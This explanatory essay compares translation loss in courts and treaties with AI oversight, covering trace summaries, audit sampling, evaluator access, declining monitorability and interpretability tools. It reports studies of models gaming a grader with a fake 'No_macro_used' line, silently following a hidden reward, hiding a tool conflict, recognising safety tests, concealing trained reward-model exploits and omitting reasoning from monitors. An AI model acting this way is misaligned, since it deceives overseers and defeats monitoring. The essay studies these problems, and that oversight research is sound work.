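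They also changed how strongly a sentence assigned blame. A Spanish speaker can say *se me cayó*, roughly "it fell from me", which presents the event as an accident. "I dropped it" describes the same event but makes the speaker responsible. Lawyers who heard only the English had no reason to object, because it is a normal answer.

Berk-Seligson then played mock jurors different versions of the same interpreted testimony. Those who heard the interpreter keep the witness's polite forms rated the witness as more convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy than did those who heard a version without them. The experiment can't show how often leaving out polite forms affects real verdicts, but it does show that a list of factual errors would miss an omission that influences listeners.

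Sandra Hale found similar changes in recorded hearings from local courts in New South Wales. In *The Treatment of Register Variation in Court Interpreting* (1997), she reports that interpreters tended to make witnesses' answers more formal in English and lawyers' questions less formal in Spanish. In her book *The Discourse of Court Interpreting* (2004), she also describes how interpreters left out small words such as "well", "now" and "you see". Lawyers use these words to challenge a witness or control the questioning, so without them the witness may hear a milder question than the court did.

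Someone other than the interpreter can cause an omission. Eva Ng, who studied recordings from Hong Kong, names one such cause in the title of her 2015 article, *Judges' Intervention in Witness Examination as a Cause of Omissions in Interpretation*. Testing interpreters more strictly wouldn't prevent these omissions, but asking judges to pause might.

### A treaty with two meanings

Keeping both versions doesn't help if nobody compares them before acting. In May 1889, Italy and Menelik II of Ethiopia signed the Treaty of Wuchale in Italian and Amharic. The treaty declared that the two versions agreed perfectly. But the Amharic text of Article 17 *allowed* Menelik to use the Italian government in his dealings with other powers, while in the Italian text he *consented* to do so. Italy told the rest of Europe that Ethiopia had become its protectorate.

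Menelik discovered the difference when European governments answered his letters by referring him to Italy. He renounced the treaty in 1893, and his army defeated the Italians at Adwa in March 1896. That October, Italy signed a new treaty that canceled the old one and recognized Ethiopia's independence. The wording helped cause the war by giving Italy a legal claim that Menelik had never knowingly accepted, but Italy also wanted to expand from its colony in Eritrea.

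People who supervise AI agents could run into the same problem on a small scale. Some Claude models' progress updates, for example, reach the customer only as summaries. Suppose the original says, "I can restart the server if you want, but it will log everyone out", and the customer sees, "I can restart the server if you want." If the customer replies "Yes", the agent takes this as agreement to log everyone out. A rule about which version prevails in a conflict, like those in many later treaties, wouldn't be enough to protect the customer, who would still have agreed to something they couldn't see. For requests like this one, the customer needs the original wording.

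### Keeping traces and linking summaries to them

For AI systems, the equivalent of the courtroom tape is the raw trace, stored unchanged beside the summary that people read. The trace is only text, so it is cheap to store. A company can store it without showing it to customers, but then has to decide who may read it. A customer whose own logs contain only an encrypted string can't check the summary against the trace.

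The archive also has to be accurate. The software that carries out a command should write the log entry, in a place the agent can't edit, to prevent falsified entries like those in the Hugging Face incident.

Each sentence in a summary could then link to the passages it came from. The earlier summary read, "The agent deleted 15 backup folders, all more than 90 days old, and freed 60 GB." A reader who opened the links for "more than 90 days old" would find 15 entries, one of them for a folder with no date. A program could also flag sentences with no links, which would catch some additions.

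Links from a summary's sentences to the source passages don't show what the summary omitted. The summary left out the note reading "keep for legal", so it has no sentence that could link to that note. To find omissions, a reviewer has to look at the passages that no sentence links to. The links may also be wrong, especially if the summarizer writes them itself, so someone has to check a few.

### How many summaries to check

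A company with millions of summaries can only check a sample. If a share *p* of summaries contain an error and a reviewer checks *n* of them at random, then

chance of seeing at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an error occurs in 1% of summaries, checking 100 summaries gives only a 63% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance takes 299 checks. An exam needs about 300 planted facts for the same reason. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance is 3 divided by the error rate.

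| Share of summaries with the error | Checks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

This assumes that the reviewer recognizes every error. A reviewer who misses half of them would need 598 checks instead of 299. If each check takes 20 minutes, 299 checks take about 100 hours, so a company will want help from AI readers. But Chu's AI readers missed many errors, so people should recheck some of the summaries AI readers approve.

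A purely random sample may also contain few of the summaries that matter most. If 100 of 10,000 summaries describe an agent deleting something, a random sample of 299 would include about three of them. It makes more sense to check all 100 and take a separate random sample from the rest. An outsider should choose which summaries to check after the company has finalized the archive, so that the company can't prepare or select them.

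The company should then publish what the reviewers found, sorted by type of error, so that readers can allow for the errors even if it never fixes the summarizer. Suppose traces contain 100 claims, 30 of which express doubt, and reviewers find that summaries drop the doubt half the time. The summaries will then contain 85 claims that sound certain, and readers can assume that about 18% of them (15 ÷ 85) were less confident in the trace.

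### Who can read the originals

Outsiders need a company's permission to read its models' hidden traces. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Instead, evaluators look at this information and share evidence and conclusions.

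The team's six members use company equipment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their publications, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. EconoTimes also cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Six people can read only a tiny share of a large company's traces, so they will depend heavily on good sampling.

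OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Neither company's terms give a general right to inspect raw traces, like the right a defendant might have to a tape of his own interrogation.

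METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which gives the first results from this kind of access, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk with the public, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

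METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. It also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This tells readers more than a customer learns from a reasoning summary, which normally doesn't show what the summarizer left out. But readers still have to trust METR, much as people in court trust an expert who has heard a tape that they haven't.

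### Saying what somebody examined

When a company or evaluator reports that "we read the model's reasoning and found nothing suspicious", the statement could refer to raw traces or to summaries. These are very different kinds of evidence. Li and colleagues proposed in November 2026 that every such claim should name the material examined. Li and colleagues sort this material into four levels of access:

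1. the model's internal computation, including its activations
2. the raw reasoning trace
3. a processed version of the trace, such as a company's summary
4. an explanation written for users.

A reader can lose information at each step down the list. The proposed statement would also name the claimed property, such as a monitor's ability to detect a certain behavior, and list every link between the evidence and the conclusion. It would mark each link as tested and supported, tested and not supported, or assumed without testing. A conclusion that relies on an assumption holds only if that assumption is true, and researchers shouldn't draw a conclusion that relies on a link the tests failed to support.

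Li and colleagues give the example of a university that wants to know whether a tutoring assistant defers to false claims of authority. In all 22 test cases, a monitor had correctly identified whether the claim changed the assistant's answer. The university could therefore use the monitor to flag answers in similar cases. But it shouldn't show students the trace as an account of how the assistant reached its answer, because the tests hadn't shown that the trace was one. The perfect score also didn't prove that the trace was useful, since a rule that used only the final answer would have done equally well.

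The experiments covered activations and raw traces, not companies' summaries. Unless somebody has compared a sample of summaries with their traces, someone who reads only the summaries is assuming that they match, and "we found nothing suspicious" holds only if they do. Labeling summaries as summaries wouldn't make them more accurate, but it would make it harder to present 300 summaries as 300 traces.

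### When models write less down

Even a complete archive of traces is useful only if the traces are informative. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues described readable reasoning as a fragile opportunity for safety. In March 2026, OpenAI still found its models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", but warned that this might change.

By December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, had evidence that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, as it reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than AISI anticipated when it warned of the problem in May.

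One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had solved problems that would take about 6 minutes at most, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), which summarizes the institute's findings. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty. If a model solves a 40-minute problem and writes only the answer, a reader may learn nothing about how the model solved it, even from a complete trace and a perfect summary.

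Recent models are also better at leaving specific content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they still struggle to do this throughout very long traces. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Companies could respond by also keeping a record of activations. They may not have to store the activations themselves, which would take up far more space than the text. If a company keeps the exact text and the model, it can run the text through the model again and recover almost identical activations. It would have to keep old models after replacing them, because a new model would produce different activations from the same text. An investigator could then examine the activations from any moment in an agent's work,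 even one where the agent wrote nothing useful. The investigator would still need an intermediary to interpret them.

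## Checking a translation against what the model does

Researchers can check a translation of a model's activations by acting on it and seeing whether the model behaves as the translation implies. They can't use bilingual reviewers, arbiters or tapes, because these all depend on somebody who understands the original, and nobody can read an activation.

You could test a doubtful phrasebook in the same way. If it gives a word for "water", you can say the word to a waiter and see what he brings. Getting water is some evidence that the translation is right, but the waiter may bring water to everybody, so it's worth trying a few other words too.

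### Matching messages by the beliefs they cause

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) worked with small neural networks that had learned to cooperate in games. In one game, two cars that couldn't see each other had to reach their goals without colliding, and they coordinated by exchanging lists of 64 numbers. The researchers called this language neuralese. Nobody speaks it, and there were no translated texts to learn from.

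Their solution was to compare what messages lead a listener to believe. A neuralese message and an English phrase mean roughly the same thing if a listener who receives either one forms similar beliefs about the speaker's situation. To estimate these beliefs, the researchers used records of the networks playing together and of people playing the same games. They measured the mismatch between an original message and a translation as

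mismatch = average of log(p ÷ q),

where p is the probability that the original leads a listener to give a situation, and q is the probability after the translation. The average weights each situation by p, and a perfect translation scores 0.

They illustrated the choice with a puzzle about shapes, which I simplify to a large triangle, a small pentagon and a large hexagon. The listener only has to say whether the speaker's shape is large. One language has a word for each shape, and the other has only "few sides" (the triangle) and "many sides" (the other two). If we translate "hexagon" as "many sides", the listener gives the hexagon a probability of 50%, and the mismatch is log(1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.69. If we translate it as "few sides", the listener rules the hexagon out, and the mismatch is infinite. But the listener who hears "few sides" still answers correctly every time, because the triangle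 is large too.

A translator judged only by the listener's actions may therefore score best by giving false translations. Andreas and colleagues matched beliefs instead, because they wanted people to understand the networks. They also proved that matching beliefs limits how much reward the listener can lose. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the mismatch is at most D, the listener loses at most √(2D) on average. For a mismatch of 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2. For "many sides", the limit is about 1.18, which is more than the maximum reward, so it guarantees nothing in that case.

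In the driving game, a simulated human listener used translated messages to guess which of two situations a car was in. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random translations and 77% for messages that people had written. The researchers also translated recorded human messages into neuralese and had a network drive using them. These human-network pairs completed 67% of games, compared with 64% for pairs with random translations, so the completion rate was a poor measure of translation quality.

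### Swapping the message

Later in 2017, *Emergent Translation in Multi-Agent Communication* reported that agents could learn to translate between languages by talking about images they could both see. It left abstract language to future work, and descriptions of a model's motives are highly abstract.

Agents built on language models can now send each other activations instead of text. *Beyond tokens* (2026) describes a compromise in which agents send activations to each other but use plain language wherever people need to oversee the work.

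In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) tested whether the receiving agent uses what such a message contains. They replaced the message just before it reached the receiver and kept everything else the same. On one set of mathematics problems, a message from another agent raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by 15 percentage points. A message about a different problem still raised it by 8.3 points. The remaining 6.7 points depended on the message's information about the actual problem, so even a perfect translation would have explained less than half of the improvement. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) applies the same kind of swap to models that revise a whole text in repeated passes.

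Checking a translation is much easier when researchers have a correct answer to compare it with. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) used a model's activations to recover reasoning that the model had written in a simple letter-substitution cipher. The researchers could grade the result by decoding the cipher. Activations themselves have no known correct translation, so the inventors of the natural language autoencoder (NLA) had to test its text on the model itself.

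### Editing the text and watching the model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before Opus had written anything, the NLA's text mentioned a rabbit. If the text was right, Opus had planned its rhyme, and changing the plan should change the poem.

The researchers edited the text so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers subtracted the original version from the edited one. They then added this difference, Δ, to the model's real activation, *h*, at the line break:

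new activation = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the change. Using only the difference cancels out errors that the reconstructor makes in both versions. Adding numbers to a model's activations is called *steering*.

The edit worked about half the time. One edited couplet ended "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", but others were garbled, with lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the whole activation instead of adding the difference, Opus didn't change its rhyme. But the same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

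An edit can fail even when the text is right, because the plan may sit mainly at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or the reconstructor may have rebuilt it badly. An edit could also succeed when the text is wrong, because adding the numbers for "mouse" could make a model more likely to write "mouse" even if it had no plan.

A second experiment, prompted by a case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, avoided this problem. In that case, the model had used a macro, a programming shortcut, after being told not to, and had added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. The NLA's text described the line as a trick to mislead a grader. To study such reasoning in a simpler setting, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

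The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steered Opus with the difference at one token, the bracket that closed the line of code. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with random numbers. The edit contained no number for Opus to copy, so it must have affected something that influences the choice. But small changes to the prompt altered how often Opus chose even numbers, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behavior through Anthropic's public API.

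Šekrst and Geld accept that the edit affected the choice but doubt that it revealed a belief. The added numbers carry the content of the edit, so Opus may have responded as it would to a new instruction that even numbers are penalized. We could test this by steering with "even numbers are rewarded" when the prompt doesn't mention rewards. If Opus started giving even numbers, that would show the edit can supply the idea by itself, and the original experiment would be weaker evidence of what Opus had believed.

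As a better standard, Šekrst and Geld cite an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced the model's internal features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". This edit also supplied an idea, but the researchers claimed only that the model used a representation of the state to find its capital, and that claim predicts the answer they got. A change from even to odd numbers is not enough to support the larger claim that "the model believes it will be rewarded".

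Šekrst and Geld want tests for claims about what a state does, and those tests could use the same editing method. If editing a claim doesn't change the reconstruction, readers should treat the claim as unverified. If the reconstruction does change, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the original and edited reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts.

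### Findings that other evidence confirmed

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA's text referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message, and Opus still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They examined five such conversations, each with a different language. In these, the NLA's text mentioned the language Opus would answer in well before Opus switched to it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

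Opus seemed fixated on the idea that the user's first language wasn't English, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found examples like that.

This is strong support for the account, because the NLA's text led to a specific prediction about files that the NLA did not help produce. The faulty examples explain why Opus would look for signs of another language, but they don't show whether it believed something about the user or was only preparing to write Russian.

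In another case, Opus had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had set up the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the NLA's text, Opus had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer instead of the tool's.

The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. The graph showed that features for "ends with 91" became active while Opus read the problem and influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did. The NLA's text also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave the answer. The researchers took this to mean that Opus had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. The graph confirms where the number came from, but not that interpretation.

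### Does the model suspect a test?

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to retire it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's text included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

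Nobody can look up what Opus believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect the belief and checked whether the NLA's explanations changed too. For each transcript, they ran the NLA at 50 random points in the model's responses, and an AI grader searched the explanations for mentions of a test. They counted the transcript as test-aware if at least one of the 50 explanations mentioned a test.

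| What the researchers changed | What happened to the readings |
|---|---|
| Compared tests with real use | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and 4% on ordinary coding work |
| Steered toward or away from "this is a test" | Rose or fell as expected on all six tests |
| Rewrote test questions to look more realistic | Fell or stayed the same on all 11 tests, though several changes were within the noise |

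On 7 of the 10 tests with readings above 5%, Opus never said it suspected it was being tested, so someone reading only its words would have found no sign of suspicion.

The 4% false-alarm rate is a rough estimate based on 2 of 50 coding transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%, so a reading of 6% on one test is weak evidence by itself. The consistent direction of the changes is better evidence.

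The percentages also depend on how many points the researchers check. If 0.1% of explanations mentioned a test by mistake, each independently, checking 50 explanations per transcript would produce a false alarm in about 4.9% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰), and checking 500 would produce one in about 39% of them. The researchers therefore recommend using the readings to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects it is being tested.

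A model may also suspect it is being tested even when the NLA reading is low. On the blackmail test, Opus's output mentioned this suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. The 50 sampled points usually missed the short passage containing the suspicion, and even the explanations for tokens near that passage didn't mention a test.

Asking the model afterwards whether it thought it was in a test would take less work, but the question could prompt it to notice clues it had missed, and it might not answer honestly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the NLA may be less prone to both problems. It receives only one activation at a time, so it has less information to draw new conclusions from, and its training rewards it for describing that activation fully, even if the model itself would have been dishonest.

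Šekrst and Geld reply that the three experiments show only that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. It could be a belief, but a state that registers artificial prompts or exam-style formatting would respond the same way. A message in which a student pastes in an exam question and explains that it is due tomorrow could help separate these explanations, because it looks like a benchmark but isn't a test of the model. If the reading stayed high, that would point toward formatting.

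### An audit with an answer key

Researchers can check an account of a model's motive if someone deliberately trained that motive into the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The earlier researchers first trained it on made-up documents about a University of Oxford study that listed 52 such flaws, including giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws and to hide that it was doing so.

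Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated this model as an auditing agent. To succeed, it had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited flaws in reward models. Agents with an NLA could do this without seeing any training data, a result the researchers hadn't reliably observed with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and found NLA text that connected the chocolate to "known reward model biases".

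The NLA's training text didn't include the fake study, but its two halves started as copies of the planted model, which had been trained on text about it. The verbalizer may therefore have added the connection from its own weights, much as one of the older activation readers answered questions about invented people from its own training. That would matter to an auditor who wants to know what the model was processing when it wrote the recipe, but not much to one who wants to know what the model has learned, because the knowledge came from the model either way.

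Success also depended on the layer. The successful NLA used activations from just before the model's midpoint. Explanations from NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through, the depth Anthropic used for its main tests, often mentioned individual habits but never reward models. Someone auditing a real model wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose.

The NLA helped agents explain the habits, but not find significantly more of them. It helped agents that could search all of the model's training data, because they mostly looked in the data from the later stages, which didn't contain the fake study. It gave no advantage to agents that could search only the earlier text, where a search for "reward model" usually found the study almost immediately.

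### A cause that the text never mentioned

These tests all start from something in the NLA's text, but Denamganaï studied a cause that the text left out. In that study, Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions with and without hints, such as a professor's opinion, giving a single letter and no written reasoning.

| Prompt | Qwen's answer |
|---|---|
| The question alone | B |
| A professor suggests D | D |
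| A professor suggests B | B |

The professor's opinion changed the answer in the second row but not in the third. Someone who saw only one of those two prompts couldn't be sure whether the opinion had changed the answer. Denamganaï knew because he had also asked the question without a hint.

A probe trained on the activation just before the answer could partly distinguish the two kinds of case. Given one case of each kind, it ranked them correctly 73% of the time on one set of questions and 72% on another for Qwen, and 87% and 76% for Gemma-3-12B. Guessing would give 50%. But none of the 465 NLA explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the moment of answering.

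The probe might have detected whether a hint pointed to a wrong option, rather than whether it changed the answer. Hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the others pointed to the model's own choice, which was usually right. Denamganaï therefore looked separately at questions that Qwen got wrong without a hint, where every hint pointed to a wrong option. On the first set, the probe still ranked 84% of these pairs correctly, though with so few questions the true figure could be anywhere from 67% to 96%.

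Denamganaï used the NLAs at only one point in the prompt, and their text might have mentioned the hint at another. In Anthropic's experiment with even numbers, the researchers chose the token where the reward clue had just ended, and the NLA's text did mention the clue. Anthropic also used Opus, a much larger model with a better NLA.

Still, an auditor who read only these explanations would have found no claim about the hint to edit or test. Repeating the question without the hint revealed the cause, and this test requires no translation. But the auditor has to suspect the hint before removing it, and a long agent transcript may contain thousands of things that could have influenced a decision.

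### Training a model to stay readable

Dingeto proposes relying more on probes and training the model so that they work better. His method, RECAP, adds small predictors to the model during training. Each one reads the activation at a certain layer and has to work out a chosen fact, such as whether a particular word appeared in the recent text. Their errors count against the model:

total loss = loss from predicting text + w × loss from predicting the chosen facts

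The weight w sets how much the second part matters. The model learns to store the chosen facts where a simple predictor can find them. Because the model and these predictors could develop conventions that only they share, Dingeto measures success with a new probe that wasn't used in the training.

RECAP worked almost perfectly on the invented stories where he had found private codes. New probes could read every chosen fact, new NLAs stated nearly all of them correctly, and the codes disappeared.

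The results were more mixed on Pythia-160M, a real language model, though tiny by current standards. Of the words that the NLA's text described as being in the passage, 44% to 46% were there, compared with 6% for a model without RECAP. The probe was much more reliable than the text. Given a true and a false claim from the NLA, it ranked the true one higher 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP.

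Dingeto also tried to fool the check by replacing true words in the text with false ones chosen to keep the round-trip score high. The probe still ranked 95% of pairs correctly with RECAP, but this fell to 51% without it, no better than guessing. The person editing the text can't change the activation, but that helps only if the probe can detect the relevant fact in it.

Keeping 64 chosen words readable raised Pythia's average loss by 0.01, so the model gave the correct next token about 1% less probability, a difference that could have been chance. With 512 words, the probability fell by 13% to 18%. The gain in readability didn't extend to words that Dingeto hadn't chosen, and it faded within a few hundred steps of further training unless he kept the predictors running. Most of the experiments used a single training run, and nobody has reported trying RECAP on a large model.

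Facts about motives are harder to choose. A program can check whether a word appeared in a passage, but no one has a list of the moments when a model suspected it was being tested. Denamganaï's method of repeating questions could supply labels for hints, and planted objectives could supply some labels for motives. However, a probe trained on planted motives might not recognize natural ones.

RECAP also shows what a model stores but not whether the model uses it. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's behavior hardly changed. A probe could correctly detect that a model has stored a warning even if the warning has no effect on what the model does next.

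### What behavior can't settle

Suppose an NLA's text suggests that a model would sabotage a program under some rare condition. If the condition comes up in one task in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 ordinary tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They can create it themselves if the text describes the condition. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe the trigger, even when other tools can detect it. If the model recognizes the testers' version as a test, it may also behave well despite the condition being present.

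Repeating a test doesn't help researchers choose between two accounts that predict the same result. "Opus wants the reward" and "Opus treats the reward as an instruction" both predict that Opus will choose even numbers. Researchers could try to tell them apart by adding an instruction to ignore the reward. If Opus still chose even numbers, the first account would look more likely.

Sometimes no behavioral test can distinguish between two explanations. An NLA might describe a model as softening bad news out of concern for the user, when the model may only have learned that people rate gentle answers more highly. If both explanations predict the same words in every situation anyone can set up, researchers can report that the model softens bad news, but they can't tell from its behavior which explanation is correct.
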